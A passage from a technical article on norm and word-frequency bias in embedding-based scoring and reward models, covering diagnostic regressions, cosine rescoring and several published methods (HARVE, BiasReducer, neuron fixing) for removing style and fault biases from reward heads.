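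Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*, give the most detailed account. They looked for a single vector d whose dot product with each token's output vector matches the logarithm of that token's frequency, apart from a constant. Such a vector fitted well in Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Pythia models, though not before training. Splitting the hidden state h into λd and a part at right angles to d then gives

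p(w | context) ∝ p(w)^λ × L(w)

where p(w) is the word's overall frequency and L(w) is the part that depends on the context. With λ = 1 the model uses the full effect of frequency, with λ = 0 it uses none, and with a negative λ it favours rare words.

The value of λ is high at the start of a text and falls as the context becomes more informative. When Liu, Arora and colleagues joined two unrelated articles, λ jumped at the join and then fell again. In Llama-3.1-70B, it became negative in long passages. When they reduced λ by 35% in a small Llama model solving school mathematics problems, the model made 14% fewer errors. In one problem, the change made the model choose "invited" instead of a comma, and it then included the party's host in its count. The best setting also reduced errors in all nine models in a wider test, but significantly in only two.

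A large dot product with d can come from a large norm or a small angle, and norm does not always rise with frequency. In *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026) plotted the norms of output vectors in OLMo-1B, a small language model, early in training. Norm increased with frequency up to about 10,000 occurrences, then declined for the most common tokens. If other models follow this pattern, the most common words must get their high scores from direction, not from having the largest vectors.

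### Whether the reference model cancels frequency

Dividing by the reference model's probability looks like a correction for frequency, since both models find common words likely. The formula of Liu, Arora and colleagues shows when it works. If the trained model and the reference have the same frequency direction but different values of λ, the implicit reward for a token contains the term

k (λ − λ_ref) log p(w)

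Frequency cancels only if preference training leaves λ unchanged at that point in the text. Suppose one word is 1,000 times as common as another, so their log frequencies differ by 6.9. If training lowers λ from 0.2 to 0.1, the common word loses 0.69k of implicit reward relative to the rare one. The implicit reward would then favour the rare word, even though both language models still favour the common one.

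Liu, Arora and colleagues compared 13 models post-trained for reasoning or mathematics with their base models, and in 12 of them λ was significantly closer to zero. None of these was a reward model trained on chat preferences, and that training could change λ differently. If annotators prefer typical text, training will teach the model to raise the probability of typical responses further. Dividing by the reference model's probability removes the model's original preference for typical text but leaves what training added. In GPT-2, by contrast, the fixed vector's contribution would cancel completely if training changed neither that vector nor the output vectors.

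The log-ratio can also give extreme scores to tokens that neither model would ever produce, as Christian, Thompson and colleagues found when they used the ratio between Llama and Gemma as an implicit reward. They therefore multiplied each log-ratio by the average of the token's two probabilities. A word whose probability doubles from 0.1 to 0.2 then scores 0.10, while one whose probability doubles from 0.0001 to 0.0002 scores only 0.0001. This weighting gives likely words the most extreme scores at both ends of the ranking, much as a large norm makes a dot product more extreme in either direction. With Gemma as the reference, "Freedom" came first of about 85,500 tokens and "Love" came second to last.

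## Testing a scoring model for norm bias and correcting it

To test a model for norm bias, a developer needs its vectors, a sample of scored responses and some human preferences the model wasn't trained on. The developer first checks whether norm can affect the scores, since in many models it can't.

### Find where the model normalises

Some systems that rank by dot product are ranking by cosine, because they first scale every embedding to norm 1. *Probabilistic Relevance Decisions for Semantic Retrieval* (2026) does this when scoring documents with BGE-M3 embeddings. *Scaling Laws for Embedding Dimension in Information Retrieval* (2026) does it for one family of encoders, because their dot products would otherwise grow with the number of dimensions.

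To test a retriever or recommender for norm bias, a developer only needs to compute the norms of a few hundred stored vectors. If they all equal 1, norm cannot change any ranking. For a reward model, the developer can double the hidden state just before the final normalisation and check whether the reward changes, since the norm after that layer is not a reliable guide.

### Measure the spread of norms

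If norms can affect the scores, the next step is to compare the 95th percentile of the norms with the median. A ratio near 1, as in the Yahoo!Music collection, doesn't rule out a problem if there are many candidates.

### Regress the scores

A regression can then separate norm from the things that tend to accompany it:

score = a + b₁ log(norm) + b₂ log(frequency) + b₃ log(text length) + b₄ quality

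The constant a should be fitted separately for each prompt to remove effects shared by all responses to that prompt. Doubling the norm adds 0.69b₁ to the predicted score. The developer should use a measure of frequency that matches the suspected bias.

Fitting the regression both with and without log norm helps show how much of the frequency effect works through norm. If frequency raises norm and norm raises the score, controlling for norm removes that indirect effect from b₂. Suppose b₂ is 0.10 without log norm and 0.02 with it. About four fifths of the frequency effect would then work through norm, as long as nothing else affects both norm and score, and the rest would come from direction.

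The quality label should come from people where possible. Nik Khah and Bahreini cite evidence that language-model judges prefer text they find easy to predict. Labels from such a judge would contain part of the frequency effect, so b₂ would be too small. Human annotators may cause a milder version of the same problem, since they also seem to favour typical text.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) uses a simpler comparison that needs only choices between pairs. It takes the difference in some feature between two responses and correlates it with people's choices and with the reward model's choices. If the model's correlation is higher, the model relies on the feature more than people do. Norm could serve as the feature.

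### Rescore with cosine and compare with people

The last steps are to rescore the same vectors with cosine, count how many pairs change order, and check which score agrees better with the held-out human preferences. A reward model with final normalisation doesn't need these steps because its reward is already a cosine score.

Only the pairs on which dot product and cosine disagree affect the comparison. If they disagree on 100 of 1,000 pairs and cosine is right on 60 of those, its accuracy is 2 points higher, which is two standard errors from a tie. The developer should also compare the top-ranked responses in pools as large as those the system will use.

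The following numbers are invented. Six responses to one prompt have a target of norm 1, and two panels of people rated them out of 10.

| Response | Norm | Cosine | Dot product | Panel 1 rating | Panel 2 rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 9 | 5 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 8 | 3 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 5 | 4 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 4 | 8 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 0.55 | 0.88 | 7 | 9 |
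| 6 | 2.0 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 3 | 7 |

Switching from the dot product to cosine reverses the order of 10 of the 15 pairs. Cosine agrees with panel 1 on 14 pairs, while the dot product agrees with it on only 6, so norm is a source of bias for that panel. The dot product agrees with panel 2 on 13 pairs, while cosine agrees with it on 5, so norm carries useful information for that panel.

The regression gives the same answer. With log norm as the only predictor of the dot product, its coefficient is 0.18. Adding panel 1's ratings raises it to 0.39, because the large-norm responses score well despite being worse. Adding panel 2's ratings lowers it to 0.04, because quality explains nearly all of the association. (Six responses would be far too few for a real regression.)

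| Result | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Rescaling a vector leaves its score unchanged | Norm is not the cause, so any bias is in direction |
| Norms vary, but cosine changes few ranks | Norm has little effect in pools of this size |
| Cosine changes many ranks and raises accuracy | Norm adds bias |
| Cosine changes many ranks and lowers accuracy | Norm carries useful signal |
| Cosine changes many ranks but not accuracy | Signal and bias in the norm roughly cancel |
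| Frequency still predicts the score after controlling for norm and quality | Direction favours frequent responses |

The fourth result matters most, because a developer who finds that frequent items have large norms may normalise without checking accuracy. Feng and Watanabe found this result in Contriever, but in the Qwen3 retriever with more training data, using document norms made the ranking worse. For recommenders, the result can also depend on whether the test set is balanced.

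### Why cosine can mislead after dot-product training

A fall in accuracy under cosine scoring doesn't always mean that norm was useful, because a model trained on dot products can have arbitrary cosine similarities (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024, *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*).

Suppose a user has the vector (1, 1) and two items have the vectors (3, 0) and (2, 2). The dot products are 3 and 4, and the cosines are 0.71 and 1. Now multiply the user's first coordinate by 4 and divide the first coordinate of each item by 4:

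| | User | First item | Second item | Dot products | Cosines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, 1) | (3, 0) | (2, 2) | 3 and 4 | 0.71 and 1 |
| Rescaled | (4, 1) | (0.75, 0) | (0.5, 2) | 3 and 4 | 0.97 and 0.47 |

After rescaling, the model makes the same predictions, but the cosine ranking has reversed. The norms are arbitrary too, since the first item has the larger norm before rescaling (3 versus 2.83) and the smaller one after (0.75 versus 2.06). In such a model, neither the spread of norms nor the coefficient on log norm has a fixed meaning.

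Regularisation determines whether training leaves this freedom. If X is the table of interactions, the rows of XA are the user vectors and the rows of B are the item vectors. A penalty on the product, λ‖ABᵀ‖², leaves the freedom because the two rescalings cancel, but separate penalties, λ(‖XA‖² + ‖B‖²), remove it. In the example, rescaling raises the sum of squared coordinates from 19 to 21.8, so separate penalties would favour the original. The solution can still rotate, but rotation doesn't change norms or cosines.

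Weight decay works like the separate penalties. In linear models, randomly dropping inputs during training is equivalent to the penalty on the product, which Steck and colleagues report often predicts better on new data. In the extreme case where a model has as many dimensions as items, one permitted rescaling gives every item norm 1 and a cosine of zero with every other item. Cosine and dot product then rank items identically for each user, but another permitted rescaling can make them disagree. In Steck and colleagues' simulation of 20,000 users and 1,000 items with 50 dimensions, different rescalings also gave very different similarities between items. Separate penalties make the cosines unique, but those cosines may not be the best ones.

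Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, replies that the problem comes from normalising too late. Keeping every item at norm 1 during training rules out most rescalings, because they would change the norms. Bouhsine claims to prove that it rules out every rescaling, which is slightly too strong. For example, items at (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) can be rescaled to (0.87, 0.50) and (0.87, −0.50) and keep norm 1. Almost no such rescaling would be possible with a large, varied catalogue, so a developer who wants to rank by cosine should still train with cosine.

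Rescaling coordinates can change cosines without changing dot products. A retriever that uses one encoder for both queries and documents mostly avoids this problem, because stretching a coordinate would stretch it on both sides and change the dot products. Reward models can have a version of it in their last layer, where multiplying one normalisation gain by 10 and dividing the matching coordinate of the head's weight vector w by 10 leaves every reward the same but changes the hidden vector h and its cosine with w. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) extends the point to any invertible linear change of coordinates, which keeps the information in the vectors but can change their cosines.

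### Removing known faults from the reward head

Once a model has final normalisation, its remaining biases are in direction. Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *HARVE*, correct them by editing only the head. They start from pairs in which one answer is correct and the other is "hacked", meaning that it looks similar but contains a particular fault, such as an invented court case or a missing caveat. The method has four steps:

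1. Find the three or four kinds of fault that most often mislead the reward model.
2. For each kind, take the pairs in which the hacked answer scored higher, average the differences h_hacked − h_correct, and scale the result to norm 1.
3. Compute Pw, the part of the head w that lies in the space spanned by these directions.
4. Replace w with w − αPw.

With α = 1, these directions have no effect on the head's score. All eight reward models in the study used larger values, from 1.1 to 2.5, so the edited heads penalise what they used to reward. At 2.5, the penalty is 1.5 times as strong as the original preference. Each direction came from only about nine pairs on average.

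On the targeted faults, the share of pairs in which the correct answer scored higher rose by an average of 21.1 points according to HARVE's text, or 24.0 according to its detailed results. Fine-tuning on the same examples gained about 7 points in the detailed results. HARVE's text also says that accuracy on the other faults improved for every model, but it fell by 0.4 to 1.9 points for three of the eight.

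Accuracy on RM-Bench's hard comparisons, where the better answer is plainer in style, rose by 5.3 points on average. One model's 20.7-point gain accounts for about half of that. Liu, Bo and colleagues looked at RM-Bench when choosing α, so it isn't an independent test. But one model lost 7.4 points on mathematics and another lost 7.0 on code. The researchers did not test the edited models in reinforcement learning.

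### Choosing edits for each dataset

HARVE needs examples of each fault. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, instead prepare a set of edits for seven common attributes, then choose among them for each new dataset:

1. Train a small network on the hidden-state differences between chosen and rejected responses, so that seven of its outputs track length, verbosity, formatting, emoji, confidence, hedging and sycophancy (undue agreement with the user). Text measurements and rewritten responses supply the training signal.
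2. For each attribute, compute C, the covariance between the hidden state and that output.
3. Replace w with w − λ (w·C / C·C) C. At λ = 1, the reward is no longer correlated with the output on the source data.
4. Choose the λ that changes the rewards most while lowering accuracy on ordinary preference pairs by no more than 2 points.
5. On a new dataset, rank the attributes by how strongly the rewards vary with them and how much each edit would change the rewards. Apply up to four edits, keeping their combined cost within the same limit.

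The last step needs responses and scores from the new dataset, but no preference labels. The table shows average accuracy for five reward models:

| Test | Original | Up to four edits | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, hard comparisons | 52.5% | 60.8% | 8.3 |
| Arena-StyleConflict | 32.8% | 50.8% | 18.0 |
| JudgeBiasBench | 67.0% | 73.9% | 6.9 |

These gains are weak evidence of overall accuracy. Arena-StyleConflict contains only pairs in which people rejected a response that was at least 30% longer and had at least as much formatting. A rule that always chose the shorter response would score 100%. The hard RM-Bench comparisons are one-sided in a similar way. The 2-point limit on ordinary pairs is the main protection for cases where the longer answer is better.

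In a more informative test, Liu, Miao and colleagues trained two chatbots with both the original and an edited version of a 7-billion-parameter reward model, then had Claude Sonnet 5 judge their answers to 100 new prompts. With the edited model, the share of needlessly long answers fell from 74% to 58% for one chatbot and from 70% to 55% for the other. Quality on a 10-point scale rose from 4.29 to 4.53 for the first and hardly changed for the second (4.02 and 4.01). Neither chatbot showed a measurable loss of quality, though 100 prompts could be too few to detect a small one.

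How much an edit gains depends heavily on its direction. Single edits using C gained 6.2, 15.7 and 6.0 points on the three tests, while single edits using the direction that the small network used to reconstruct the same attribute gained only about half a point on each.

### Changing neurons at scoring time

Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, leave the head alone and change the network below it:

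1. Run the reward model on 500 examples and record the activation of every neuron at the last token.
2. Find the neurons whose activations have the strongest positive and negative rank correlations with each of five features: length, number of paragraphs, overlap with the prompt, exclamation marks and bold text.
3. When scoring a new response, fix these neurons at their median values from the 500 examples and let the rest of the network run as usual.

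If two responses differ in length, these neurons can then no longer pass that difference on to the reward. The method changed 1.7% of the neurons in GRM, a 2-billion-parameter reward model, and 0.085% in the larger FsfairX. Shinoda and colleagues compared it with two simpler corrections. One subtracts 0.001 from the reward for every character, and the other estimates how rewards vary with length and subtracts that trend. The table shows accuracy on RM-Bench:

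| Model and correction | Easy | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRM | 86.7 | 45.7 | 68.0 |
| GRM, length penalty | 84.0 | 51.3 | 68.9 |
| GRM, length trend removed | 69.5 | 67.0 | 68.9 |
| GRM, neurons fixed | 86.2 | 47.6 | 68.6 |
| FsfairX | 88.4 | 49.8 | 71.3 |
| FsfairX, length penalty | 82.4 | 59.6 | 73.0 |
| FsfairX, length trend removed | 59.6 | 80.1 | 71.3 |
| FsfairX, neurons fixed | 89.0 | 49.0 | 71.2 |

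Fixing neurons lowers accuracy on the easy comparisons only slightly, but it also corrects little. The plain length penalty did better overall on both models. Removing the length trend from FsfairX overcorrected, making it much better at the hard comparisons than at the easy ones. In the HARVE paper's tests, HARVE raised the same model's accuracy on the hard comparisons by 3.9 points, but the paper gives no results for the easy ones.

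Shinoda and colleagues also used the reward models to label training data for two chatbots. Fixing neurons raised the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 by 0.4 to 4.4 points in all four combinations of chatbot and reward model. The plain win rate rose in three. With FsfairX, the preferred response was the longer one in 63% of pairs both before and after the fix, so reduced length bias can't explain the gains there. Some of those gains may be chance variation between training runs.

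### Matching the correction to the cause

| Cause | Correction |
|---|---|
| Frequent items have large norms, and cosine does not lower accuracy | Divide item vectors by their norms when ranking |
| Norms contain both signal and bias | Raise norms to a power between 0 and 1, chosen on held-out preferences |
| Document norms help a retriever | Keep them, and try normalising only the queries in training |
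| Dot-product training has left the cosines arbitrary | Retrain with normalisation inside the loss |
| Reward training neglects pairs with similar hidden states | Reweight the pairs with NormBT |
| A reward model favours length alone | Subtract a small length penalty |
| A reward model favours a known fault | Edit the head with HARVE, using examples of the fault |
| A reward model favours several features of style | Edit the head with BiasReducer |
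| Only a mild correction is acceptable | Fix the neurons that track the feature |

None of the three methods for reward models has a tested edit for word frequency. BiasReducer could in principle use a response's average word frequency as an eighth attribute, with rewrites that swap common words for rarer synonyms. The edit might also remove a legitimate preference for clear writing, so the developer would need to test it on pairs where the plainer wording is better and on pairs where it is worse.
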